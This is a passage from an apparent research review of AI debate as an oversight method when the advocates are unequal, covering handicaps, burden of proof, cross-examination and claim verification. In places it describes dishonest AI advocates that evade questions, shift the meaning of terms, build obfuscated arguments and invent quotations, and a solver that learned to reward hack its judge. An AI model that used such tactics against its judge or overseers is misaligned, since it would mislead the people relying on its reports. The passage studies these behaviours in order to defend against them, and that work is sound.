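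Their loop controlled length, and they discovered the equal persuasion afterwards. A tester calibrating a handicap would have to control the win rate directly, and should check different kinds of question separately. An advocate limited to 60 words may be too weak on a question that needs a long chain of evidence and still too strong on a simple one, and the two errors can cancel out in the average. The supplier may also train its advocate to write better short arguments, and the limit will then be too loose.

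### Taking the gap off the verdict

A verdict offset adjusts the result of a debate without changing the debate itself. The judge reports its confidence in each side, and the organisers convert this into a margin and subtract a fixed number of points from the stronger advocate's margin. On the rating scale used for the advocates, the margin is 400 × log10(odds). A confidence of 76% corresponds to a margin of 200 points, so with a 200-point offset the stronger advocate wins only if the judge is more than 76% confident in its answer.

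The invented example with a truth advantage of 200 points shows what handicapping could achieve. Suppose one advocate is 200 points stronger than the other and the judge's margin follows the rating formula exactly.

| Offset (points) | Judge right when the stronger advocate has the correct answer | Judge right when the weaker advocate has it | Judge right overall, with sides assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
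| 0 | 91% | 50% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 85% | 64% | 74.5% |
| 200 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 | 64% | 85% | 74.5% |
| 400 | 50% | 91% | 70.5% |

An offset equal to the gap restores the accuracy of a debate between equals. An error of 200 points in either direction lowers accuracy to 70.5%, which is no better than using no offset. Small errors reduce accuracy only slightly, and any offset smaller than twice the true gap is better than none. If the organisers suspect that the side with the worse case has paid for the better advocate, they should favour a larger offset.

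The judge's margin is hard to measure. Khan and colleagues asked human judges to state their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and the judges were right on 94% of them, so stated confidence does carry information. But human judges were underconfident in debates, so requiring a stated 76% would demand more of the stronger side than the formula intends. A scale that stops at 95% also limits the margin to about 510 points, and the stronger side could never win if the offset were larger than that.

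AI judges, by contrast, were overconfident. In a quarter of cases, GPT-4-Turbo remained more than 98% confident even though it reversed its verdict when the answers swapped positions. A confidence of 98% is a margin of about 676 points, so an offset of 200 would hardly ever change the result. With either kind of judge, setting the threshold from practice debates is safer than using the formula. The tester has the advocates swap sides on every question and looks for the confidence level at which the stronger one wins half the time.

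The other difficulty is that the strength gap varies from one debate to the next. In the holiday example, Bob's ignorance of expedited passports loses him a debate about Bali but would make no difference in a debate about two destinations that need no passport. Suppose that the gap is zero in half of all debates and 400 points in the rest. The judge would be right 68% of the time with no offset and 70.5% with an offset of 200 points, the average gap. The offset would recover less than a third of the accuracy lost to the gap. It can't supply a fact that neither side has mentioned, such as the existence of the expedited service. An offset also corrects for the gap twice if the judge knows who is stronger and already allows for it.

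### Who has to prove the case

Organisers can place the burden of proof on the stronger advocate, so that it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A heavier burden of proof resembles a verdict offset stated in words. Economists have studied the burden of proof mostly for parties with unequal information, and having more information is a common reason for an advocate to be stronger.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was better even if the arbitrator's own investigation would, on average, have left it as well informed as they were, because the arbitrator could allocate the burden of proof and so learn something even from a contest that seemed inconclusive. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) explains that an arbitrator who could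 verify what each party knew could treat any silence as an admission. Usually the arbitrator can't verify this, so it can't tell whether a silent party is withholding evidence or has none.

How much to read into silence therefore depends on who was likely to have the evidence. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, work this out for a lawsuit over careless behaviour. Both parties have some basic evidence, and either may also have a further file, which they can hide but not forge. In one example, nobody produces the file. If both were equally likely to have it, the odds that the defendant was careless are about 0.9 to 1, and the defendant wins. If the defendant had an 80% chance of having it and the plaintiff 60%, the silence counts more against the defendant, so the odds rise to about 1.2 to 1 and the plaintiff wins. With those chances reversed, the odds fall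 to 0.65 to 1.

The burden should therefore tend to fall on the better informed party. In the dispute over a software failure, the company that holds the logs should lose if it doesn't produce them when they could settle the question. This kind of handicap encourages the stronger side to reveal more, whereas a cap makes it say less. The same reasoning applies to an advocate that is better at finding evidence, because if it searches thoroughly and finds nothing, there is probably less to find. It doesn't apply to an advocate whose only advantage is a more persuasive style.

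The organisers should announce the burden of proof before the debate starts. Demougin and Fluet show that the same general rules of proof can lead to two stable outcomes. If defendants expect to lose on the basic evidence alone, those with helpful evidence will produce it, and the court can reasonably hold the others' silence against them. If defendants expect to win, they have no reason to pay for producing more evidence, and the court can learn nothing from their silence. Announcing the rule in advance leads everyone to the first outcome, which is better.

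The most extreme handicap is to bar one side from speaking. Emons and Fluet (2019) describe this as a crude way of placing the burden on the other side, since the decision will tend to favour the barred party if the other stays silent. In an AI debate, it would leave the judge with only one advocate, which defeats the purpose of a debate.

The burden of proof can also correct for unequal resources. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) models a contest in which two parties pay to inform the people who will decide. An earlier draft (Pesendorfer, 2006) applies the model to a trial and assumes that each advocate continues until the judge's opinion has turned so far against it that going on isn't worth the expense. The best burden of proof then favours the advocate with higher costs by more than enough to offset its disadvantage. If each side is equally likely to be right at the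 outset, that advocate should win more than half the time. In the rating example, by contrast, the ideal offset exactly cancels the gap. The results differ because a lighter burden in this model also changes how long each side is willing to continue.

All these models assume the judge understands the parties' incentives and draws the right conclusions. It is unclear what an AI judge would do if told that one side bears "a heavier burden", so a numerical threshold is easier to test.

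### When the stronger side is right

When the stronger advocate has the correct answer, even the ideal offset in the table above lowers the judge's accuracy, from 91% to 76%. A cap has a further drawback, since it changes what the judge reads.

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how much harder it makes it for the truth to win. Suppose that a word limit makes the two advocates exactly equal but also reduces the advantage of arguing for the truth, because the correct answer often needs more explanation. In the example, accuracy without any remedy is 70.5%. Two equal advocates would match that with an average truth advantage of about 150 points, so if the cap leaves the weaker advocate's truth advantage at 200 points, it improves accuracy as long as the stronger advocate's stays above roughly 100. A tester can check this in the practice debates by comparing the judge's overall accuracy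 with and without the cap.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful principle here. It proposes that when people have opposing values on an issue, an AI's answer should get about equal approval from each side. An answer that everyone dislikes could also meet that condition, so the paper adds another, that no other answer could please one side more without pleasing the other less. It cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form".

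Their experiment suggests that this kind of balance is achievable. More than 7,400 Americans rated AI responses on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. The responses that most often met the standard contained one short paragraph for each side, both written by GPT-5.4. Approval of these responses differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than people's approval of responses that argued only for their own view.

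A cap that weakens the stronger side's case without improving the weaker side's would fail this test. A verdict offset would pass because the judge hears both cases in full. Giving the weaker side a better advocate would also pass. The principle has limited weight in a debate about facts, because two sides can approve equally of a wrong answer. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value and measured approval.

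The objection also depends on the arguments lost to a handicap being good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to tell what matters most, so a judge might learn more from a shorter case. Khan and colleagues also tested single experts, who each argued to a judge for one answer without an opponent. As these experts chose from more drafts, those arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one, and the judges became less accurate, whereas in debates between equals they became more accurate. A debate in which one side can barely respond is closer to the single-expert case, so a limit on drafts is probably most useful when the gap between the advocates is very large.

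### Strengthening the weaker side

The organisers could instead close the gap by giving the weaker side its opponent's model or the money to match it. In the example, this produces the same 76% accuracy as an ideal handicap if the truth advantage stays at 200 points. It does better if the truth advantage grows with strength, though the evidence for that is mixed. If the truth advantage were 300 points for both advocates, for instance, the judge would be right 85% of the time.

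Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and explanations for every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had picked poor quotations. A cap on the opposing debater would not have improved those quotations.

The 2006 draft by Pesendorfer allows a more precise comparison. In its model, both advocates provide honest evidence, and the judge's accuracy depends on how persistent they are:

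accuracy = 1/2 + (a × b) / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two advocates' persistence, on a scale from 0 to 1. An advocate with a persistence of 0.9 gives up when the judge thinks it has only a 5% chance of being right, and one with a persistence of 0.2 gives up at 40%. Accuracy depends on both numbers, so a very persistent advocate adds little to it if the opponent gives up early.

Making information harder for the stronger advocate to obtain makes that advocate less persistent and its opponent more persistent, because the opponent now sees the contest as winnable. This helps the judge overall only when the gap between the advocates is large. Even if the stronger advocate would never give up, the handicap helps only when the weaker one gives up while the judge still thinks it has more than about a 26% chance of being right. When the gap is smaller, the handicap makes the judge less accurate.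 Making information easier for the weaker advocate to obtain always makes the judge more accurate.

The difference can be large. If the two advocates have the persistence of 0.9 and 0.2 just described, the judge is right 66% of the time, and the model implies that information costs the weaker advocate about 13 times as much as the stronger one. The best possible surcharge on the stronger advocate would multiply its costs by about eight and raise accuracy to 69%. Halving the weaker advocate's costs would raise accuracy to 75%. The model probably understates the value of restraining the stronger side because it leaves out dishonest arguments, which are a major reason for wanting a handicap.

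Strengthening an advocate can be hard. The coaching in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave experienced debaters a total of sixteen hours of paid preparation, but they still trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points. The debaters could learn from the AI only between conversations. During conversations, they had to write every message themselves, and the software blocked copying and pasting. The experiment therefore shows that training people is a slow way to close the gap, but it did not test how they would have done with the AI's help during conversations.

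Money may also achieve less when spent on the weaker side than on the stronger one. According to the working-paper version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. If that holds for AI debate, giving the weaker side a few extra documents may help little, and the organisers would do better to give it everything its opponent has.

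## Cross-examination and extra turns for rebuttal

Handicaps restrict what the stronger advocate can do, whereas cross-examination makes it answer questions about its own case. The term covers several different procedures. The judge can question the advocates about whatever it doesn't understand, or the advocates can question each other while the judge reads the answers. If an advocate is an AI system, its opponent can also ask a separate copy of it, which hasn't seen the later turns, what an earlier term or claim meant. A related remedy is to add turns in which each side replies to the other's last argument.

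Almost all the evidence comes from equal advocates. The exception is a study that compared debate with a cooperative procedure and had different models face each other.

### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues found that letting a judge question the advocates did not improve accuracy, even though the judge knows best what it is unsure about. In one test, human judges could comment after each round, raise a particular sub-problem or question either advocate, and they were exactly as accurate as when they read a finished transcript. In a separate test on 400 questions, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the advocates, and every AI judge that then read the debates was less accurate than when the debates had no such questioning. Those models date from early 2024 or before, and a current model may ask better questions.

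The judges' mistakes suggest why their questions helped so little. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the advocate for the right answer had failed to address a judge's question in only 5% of debates, though some of these debates allowed no questions. In 26%, that advocate had not responded adequately to its opponent's arguments. Making the advocates answer each other therefore seems more promising than letting judges ask questions.

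Judges also struggled when they questioned a single expert who was defending the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge could not get the key evidence from the expert. The expert quoted passages that seemed to fit its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it, and a judge who had not read the story did not know what to ask for. A very one-sided debate could cause the same problem.

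Judges did better with skilled people on both sides. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advocates and judges in debates about stories that the judge had not read. In each round, the judge wrote comments or questions, gave its current probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. It scored points by this formula:

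score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge therefore gained from another round only if it raised that probability enough, for example from 80% to 83%. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge could ask questions in both arrangements, so the ten-point difference reflects the value of an opponent, and the study doesn't show how much the questions helped.

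The study identifies a mistake that organisers can prevent. In 33% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing its mind, so the advocates could not answer the reasoning that decided the debate.

### Questions between the advocates

An opposing advocate knows the material and has a better idea than the judge of what to ask. But the stronger advocate is probably better at both asking and answering questions. In the holiday example, if Alice asks Bob whether a passport can arrive in time, his honest "I don't know" will sound like an admission. He could ask her whether a faster service exists, but only if he realizes there might be one.

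In 2019, a team at OpenAI staged debates between people about tricky physics puzzles, with one side defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest side often evaded questions by ignoring them, claiming they were too vague to answer, or asking a question in return, and the judge lost track of which points were still open. The dishonest side could also frame the problem in a misleading way, so that the honest side spent its time attacking that framing and never presented its own case.

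Questioning could also help the weaker side, because asking a question can take much less work than answering it. An advocate that can't find the flaw in an argument can still ask which document supports each step. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger when AI advocates are unequal, so a tester should check in the practice debates.

### Asking a copy what it meant

The OpenAI team tried to prevent evasion by splitting debates into small claims. Each side broke its answer into parts, the other side objected to one of them, and the next round dealt with that part alone. This led to a new trick, in which an advocate used a term loosely and chose its meaning later, depending on which part was attacked.

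Suppose an advocate claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If its opponent challenges the claim about 5 to 10, the advocate explains that "between" includes both end points, and names 5 and 7. If its opponent challenges the addition, the advocate explains that the ranges don't overlap, so it has counted nothing twice. Either explanation would be reasonable alone, but they contradict each other.

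Cross-examining a copy prevents this. The system running the debate saves a copy of the advocate at the point when the advocate makes its claims. The opponent asks the copy exactly what "between 5 and 10" means before choosing what to attack, so the copy can't adapt its answer to the attack. In the team's version of this example, the copy answers that the range covers numbers above 5, up to and including 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the opponent attacks the claim that there are two and quotes the copy's answer to the judge. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have attacked the addition instead.

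If several copies of an advocate give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. If the copies refuse to commit to an answer, the opponent can quote the refusal when the advocate later relies on the claim. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers an advocate chooses to quote.

In theory, cross-examining copies makes debate considerably more powerful. With ideal advocates and a judge who can read only a short transcript, ordinary debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, a class known as PSPACE. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class. But the proof relies on the two advocates being copies of each other, so that each can predict the other's answers. Advocates from rival companies can't do that, and the weaker one may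 ask about the wrong term or not notice that an answer has exposed a weakness.

The practical evidence is a few worked cases in which the method seemed to help, with no measured gain in accuracy. The method also requires the organisers to run the advocates themselves or trust the suppliers to provide genuine copies. For human advocates, the OpenAI team suggested teams of two, with one partner waiting outside the room until someone challenges a definition, but had not tested this.

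### Extra turns for rebuttal

An extra turn lets an advocate answer an attack even if nobody asks it the right question. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this while training a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The same model played a solver, which gave an answer and its reasoning, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A smaller Gemini model judged whether the solver was right, and its verdicts determined the rewards for both roles. Without a critic, the solver gradually learned to win the judge's approval with incorrect solutions.

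In preliminary tests with the standard judge, letting the solver reply to the critic brought no further benefit. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. During training, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when the solver could reply and deteriorated fastest when there was no critic. With the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been under the standard judge with criticism alone.

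The transcripts help to explain this. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Once the solver could reply, the judge seemed to pay attention to the mathematical details, even though the replies used capital letters and accusations. A right of reply therefore helps most when the judge can't check the dispute itself.

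The same model argued both sides in this experiment, and its criticisms and replies had a word limit. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. A stronger advocate might exploit unlimited rebuttals in the same way.

The formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* also suggests that more turns can help. Each side reveals one true fact per round to a judge who weighs the facts correctly. If there are at least as many rounds as relevant facts, the right answer wins, because either side can reveal every relevant fact by itself. With fewer rounds, the judge can be badly wrong. The model assumes that both sides know every fact, but a weaker advocate may not know the ones that matter.

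In the same model, speaking second never hurts and can help, because the second speaker chooses its fact after seeing the other's. This fits the tournament by Carro and colleagues, in which the second speaker usually had a large advantage. Adding a rebuttal for one side may therefore change which side benefits from speaking last. To avoid this, organisers can have both sides write their rebuttals at the same time.

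Real judges can also lose track of a long debate. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo held steady. These extra rounds differed from the rebuttal that helped weaker judges more. In that rebuttal, the solver answered a specific attack in an exchange of only three turns, whereas advocates in the longer debates often repeated quotations they had already used. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. One reply to each serious attack is probably worth having, but there is little evidence that many more turns would help.

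### Narrowing the disagreement

Advocates can also use extra turns to find out where they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a procedure in which each adviser reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step on which they differ, and then either keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher than with debate for the weakest group of judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the two stronger groups.

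The gain for weak judges is less impressive than it sounds, because debate did poorly in these tests. In the main comparison, which used weak judges and two pairs of advisers, the judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate, 57.0% after reading separate statements from advisers who had not communicated, and 62.1% after the cooperative procedure. On the same questions, the more accurate adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who always trusted that adviser would have done better than under any of the three procedures.

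The cooperative procedure also leaves the judge with little to do. When the advisers agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The outcome therefore depended on which adviser gave way, so an advocate could have a large advantage merely by being more stubborn. Often the adviser with the right answer gave way. GPT-4o switched to the other answer in 86% of its moves, including 36% in which it abandoned the right answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 switched in 46%. On the hardest set of questions, judges who relied on this pair were right about 38% of the time after the cooperative procedure and 57% after reading separate statements.

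Advocates for two companies are unlikely to adopt each other's answers, and the procedure assumes that the advisers are generally honest. The advocates could still use part of the procedure by each stating, before the arguments begin, which disputed step they think decides the case. If both name the same step, the judge has a much smaller question to settle.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Questions and rebuttals work only if someone can find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported on further debates between people and found that a dishonest advocate can often construct an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find, even if the opponent is sure there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and at the time Barnes and Christiano had no solution.

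Testing whether a number is prime is one example. Suppose a number with several hundred digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, which could take impossibly long. The dishonest advocate says the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the honest advocate doesn't know which, so it has to choose a range at random. If the dishonest advocate keeps splitting the chosen range into ten, the honest one has only a one in a thousand chance of choosing the range with the factor three times in a row.

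Questioning a copy of the dishonest advocate doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know where the factor is either and can answer every question consistently. Matching the advocates' strength also fails, since neither can find the factor. A strength gap probably makes the problem worse, because a stronger advocate can construct longer arguments and a weaker one is less able to search them.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras look for rules that protect the honest side. In the debates they describe, the honest side needs little more computing than it would need to solve the problem alone. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however much computing the problem takes. If AI systems were drafting a contract, for example, people would check only a small, fixed number of sentences, regardless of its length.

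This is encouraging for a weaker advocate, because the work it must do depends on the problem, not on its opponent's resources. But the honest side has to be able to work through the solution step by step to identify a step that the other side got wrong. The argument about the ten ranges doesn't meet this condition, because searching all of them would take far too long.

The same three researchers address arguments of that kind in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One advocate again divides its case into parts, but the other now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of choosing one to attack. The first advocate then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

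In the prime number example, the honest advocate can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. One of them is false, but the dishonest advocate can't tell which, so it can't show that 90% is the wrong estimate for any particular range. The honest advocate can therefore express doubt about the whole argument without locating the flaw.

Under this rule, an honest advocate can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but may lose with much less. An opponent with a vastly more powerful computer might find the factor, pick one of the nine ranges that don't contain it, and show that 90% was too low. This is a reason to equalise the two sides' computing power even when the rules are designed to protect the honest advocate.

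The guarantee also requires the correct answer to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. An argument that fails if any one of ten claims is false isn't stable, so an honest advocate with only that kind of argument may be unable to win. Finally, the proof shows that a good estimating strategy exists, but not that an AI system would learn it in training.

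A more radical approach is to do without the second advocate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a verifier, with similar limits on how much computing each needs. If such proofs became practical for ordinary disputes, each company could be required to prove its own claims, and the gap in strength between advocates would matter less.

### Choosing the rules

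The opposing advocate should ask most of the questions, since it knows the material, and each side should have the same number. The questions should be about terms and claims the other side has used, because otherwise an advocate could ask about something so obscure that even honest copies would disagree. The judge can ask for an explanation of anything it hasn't understood, but the evidence doesn't justify building the debate around the judge's questions. A judge that changes its mind should have to hear one more round before deciding.

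Questioning a copy of an advocate takes little compute, so an opponent can question several instead of relying on one answer. In the dispute over a software failure, suppose one company claims its update was "complete" before the crash. When its opponent asks what this means, a copy of the company's advocate answers "installed" 70% of the time and "downloaded" 30% of the time. Asking five copies would reveal both meanings 83% of the time. But honest copies also make mistakes. If each has a 2% chance of giving the wrong meaning, at least one of the five will do so about 10% of the time.

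A better rule is to ask ten copies and count their answers as a contradiction only if each meaning appears at least twice. This would catch the evasive advocate 85% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest one less than 2% of the time.

An advocate that evades a question should lose the right to rely on the claim it was asked about, but not the whole debate. In the software dispute, a company whose advocate won't say what "complete" means could no longer argue that the update was complete before the crash. A harsher penalty would mainly hurt the weaker advocate, which is more likely to have no answer. An advocate that says "I don't know" should lose only the claims that depend on the answer, unless the question concerns records that its own side holds. In that case, the judge should use the burden of proof to decide how to treat the missing answer.

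## Checking the advocates' evidence

Cross-examination can force an advocate to say exactly what it means, but the judge still has to find out whether what it says is true. A verification tool checks a claim or quotation against a source the judge trusts. It should help most when the stronger advocate's advantage comes from inventing or distorting facts, because the weaker advocate no longer has to expose each falsehood without help. It helps much less when the stronger advocate is better at choosing which true facts to present.

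The experiments that compared debates with and without such a tool used two copies of the same model as advocates, so applying their results to unequal advocates requires some inference.

### How the tools work

The simplest tool checks quotations. Khan and colleagues built one for their debates about science-fiction stories. Each advocate put its quotations between markers, and a program searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled each quotation verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

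A match proves that the words are in the source, but not that they mean what the advocate claims. Suppose a manual in the software dispute says "the update is safe to install once the backup has finished". An advocate could quote only "the update is safe to install" and still pass the check. Since the program ignores punctuation, an advocate could also present a question in the source as a statement. Organisers can easily expose both tricks by showing the judge the text around each quotation.

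Exact matching can't check a claim that paraphrases the source or combines several facts. A model can read the source and judge whether it supports such a claim, but the model makes mistakes of its own. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that limits these mistakes. A model assesses each relevant passage and gives the claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. A program then checks the verdict against the assessments. A verdict of supported or refuted requires at least one passage that the model judged to point that way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. A supported verdict also requires evidence for everything the claim asserts. If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be conflicting evidence. The program changes any verdict that breaks these rules to "not enough information".

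### Deciding what to check

The organisers first need a source that both sides accept. A short story is ideal because it contains every fact about its world. Logs of a software failure are less reliable, since the company that holds them may have lost or edited some. The organisers should copy the logs as early as possible, and neither side should control the checking tool or be the only one paying for it.

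The organisers also have to decide who picks the claims to check. A judge who doesn't know the subject may waste checks on unimportant details, and an advocate choosing from its own claims will pick true ones. Its opponent has the most reason to pick false claims, but a weaker opponent may fail to spot them. It is safest to check every claim an advocate relies on, which is often practical when a model does the checking. When it isn't, each side could choose some of its opponent's claims and the organisers could pick others at random.

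A fixed number of checks favours an advocate that makes many claims. Suppose one advocate makes 12 claims and the other 37, like the restricted and unrestricted AI in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. If each makes one decisive false claim and the organisers check five claims from each at random, they have a 42% chance of finding the first advocate's false claim but only a 14% chance of finding the second's. The organisers should therefore check more claims from an advocate that makes more.

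Some evidence links a larger checking budget to better verdicts. *VeRA* (2026) compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate system on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. On average, the single judge accepted 24.7 wrong answers and rejected 27.7 correct ones per run, while the debate system accepted 3.0 wrong answers and rejected 21.0 correct ones. But the debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one, so the improvement may owe as much to the extra checking as to the debate.

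Finally, the organisers should decide what the judge should conclude when the source doesn't address a claim. A tool that reports "false" whenever it finds no support will penalise advocates for gaps in the records. The lack of any mention is evidence against a claim only if the source would have mentioned the event. If a log records every restart and shows none at noon, there was probably no restart then, but the judge learns nothing from a user manual that doesn't mention one. The organisers should announce in advance which records they regard as complete.

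### What quotation checks achieved

Khan and colleagues tested how much their tool mattered by having GPT-4-Turbo debate with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. The AI judge was by far the most accurate when it read only quotations. It was least accurate when it read only arguments, because the advocate for the wrong answer could lie more easily. The advocates' own prose therefore helped the wrong answer more than the right one. The researchers still allowed both quotations and arguments in their main experiments, since people find that form more natural to read.

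Organisers could get part of this benefit by showing the judge the quotations and asking for a provisional verdict before it reads the arguments. This idea is untested and would suit only disputes where the documents contain the answer.

Quotation checks can widen the strength gap between advocates, because the weaker one loses more of its evidence. Among the debaters that Khan and colleagues compared, the stronger ones used more verified quotations, while the weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. Losing evidence is a good result when the evidence was false, but not when the weaker advocate has the right answer and has copied a genuine passage with one word wrong. The program should therefore return a failed quotation to the advocate for correction before the judge sees it.

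If the corrected quotation fails too, the program should delete it. Labelling it as unverified is weak protection, because Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed quotations with that label despite instructions not to.

Human judges also depended heavily on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, 13 said that quotations were the main basis for their decisions. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the advocate for the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often this advocate never used a passage from the story that clearly proved its answer or disproved its opponent's claim. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. (A wrong verdict could have several causes.) The tool worked as intended in these debates, but it could check only the quotations that the advocates chose to show.

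### When a few checks made verdicts worse

A small experiment from 2026, published as a forum post, found that a judge can do worse with a verification tool than without one. The author used a model to invent three continents, write a page-long description of each, and write 106 questions that required combining several facts. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask another copy of the same model whether the text supported an assertion, and the copy could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B itself or Llama 3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

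| Checks allowed | Wrong answer won, larger judge | Wrong answer won, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge made about five times as many mistakes with two checks as with none. The rise for the smaller judge is less certain (p is roughly 0.02 if the debates are treated as independent). The perfect score with twenty checks is weak evidence because it comes from only 39 debates, while each of the other figures comes from 318. A judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time, as this one was without checks, would make no mistakes in 39 debates nearly half the time.

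To find the causes, the author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. About 60% of the larger judge's errors in these debates arose because the checking model had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest advocate. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it, and the checking model replied "no". If the judge had asked about the payment and the lack of dispute separately, the answers should have been "yes" and "not addressed". The rules in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* would also have blocked the "no", unless the model had misread a passage as contradicting the claim.

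Errors like this do the most damage to an accurate advocate. A checking model might catch 90% of false claims but also reject 5% of true ones. If 95% of an advocate's claims are true, then out of every 1,000 claims the model will reject 45 false ones and about 48 true ones, so more than half of its rejections will be mistakes. A judge should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to read the passage, not as proof that the advocate lied.

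The smaller judge usually went wrong for a different reason. In about 80% of the cases, the checking model correctly confirmed a claim by the dishonest advocate that was irrelevant to the question, and the judge took this as a sign that the advocate was right. In the software dispute, the supplier's advocate might say that the update passed all its tests, and the records might confirm it. The judge needs to ask how likely that would be under each answer:

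new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact if the update was harmless / chance of the fact if the update caused the crash)

Suppose 95% of harmless updates pass their tests, and so do 90% of those that later cause a crash. Confirming that an update passed its tests multiplies the odds that it is harmless by only 1.06, so a judge who was undecided should be 51% confident of that. A judge who counts confirmed claims would give this one far too much weight.

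These results call for caution because they come from one forum post, with equal advocates and fairly weak models. The larger judge was already right 98% of the time without checks, so the tool could add almost nothing to its accuracy. In the published example question, the right answer included specific figures and the wrong one did not, which may have helped the judge identify the right one. The experiment is good evidence that both kinds of mistake occur, but it doesn't show how common they would be in a real dispute.

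### Judges who don't check

Some judges fail to check claims that they could check without a tool. Elasky and colleagues studied this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. If the critic gave an input that would break a program, for example, the judge could work through that input itself.

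Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions. Removing the later rebuttals, which left a single criticism, made no measurable difference.

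To explain this split, the researchers reviewed the judges' reasons for their correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judge had worked through the problem itself in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. In an unsuccessful pairing of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did so 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer and 31% when it also heard a critic. In the other unsuccessful pairing, of small Qwen models, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. When they heard both the proposer and a critic, these judges tended to summarise the two opinions instead of testing them.

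The critics in the two unsuccessful pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Because both problems occurred together, the study can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues also warn that their analysis doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides, since their critic was free to agree with the proposer.

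Still, the result suggests a useful test to run before a debate between unequal advocates. The judge and the weaker advocate separately mark the same practice answers as right or wrong. If the advocate does no better than the judge, its objections will probably add little, however carefully the judge checks them.

### People and models as judges

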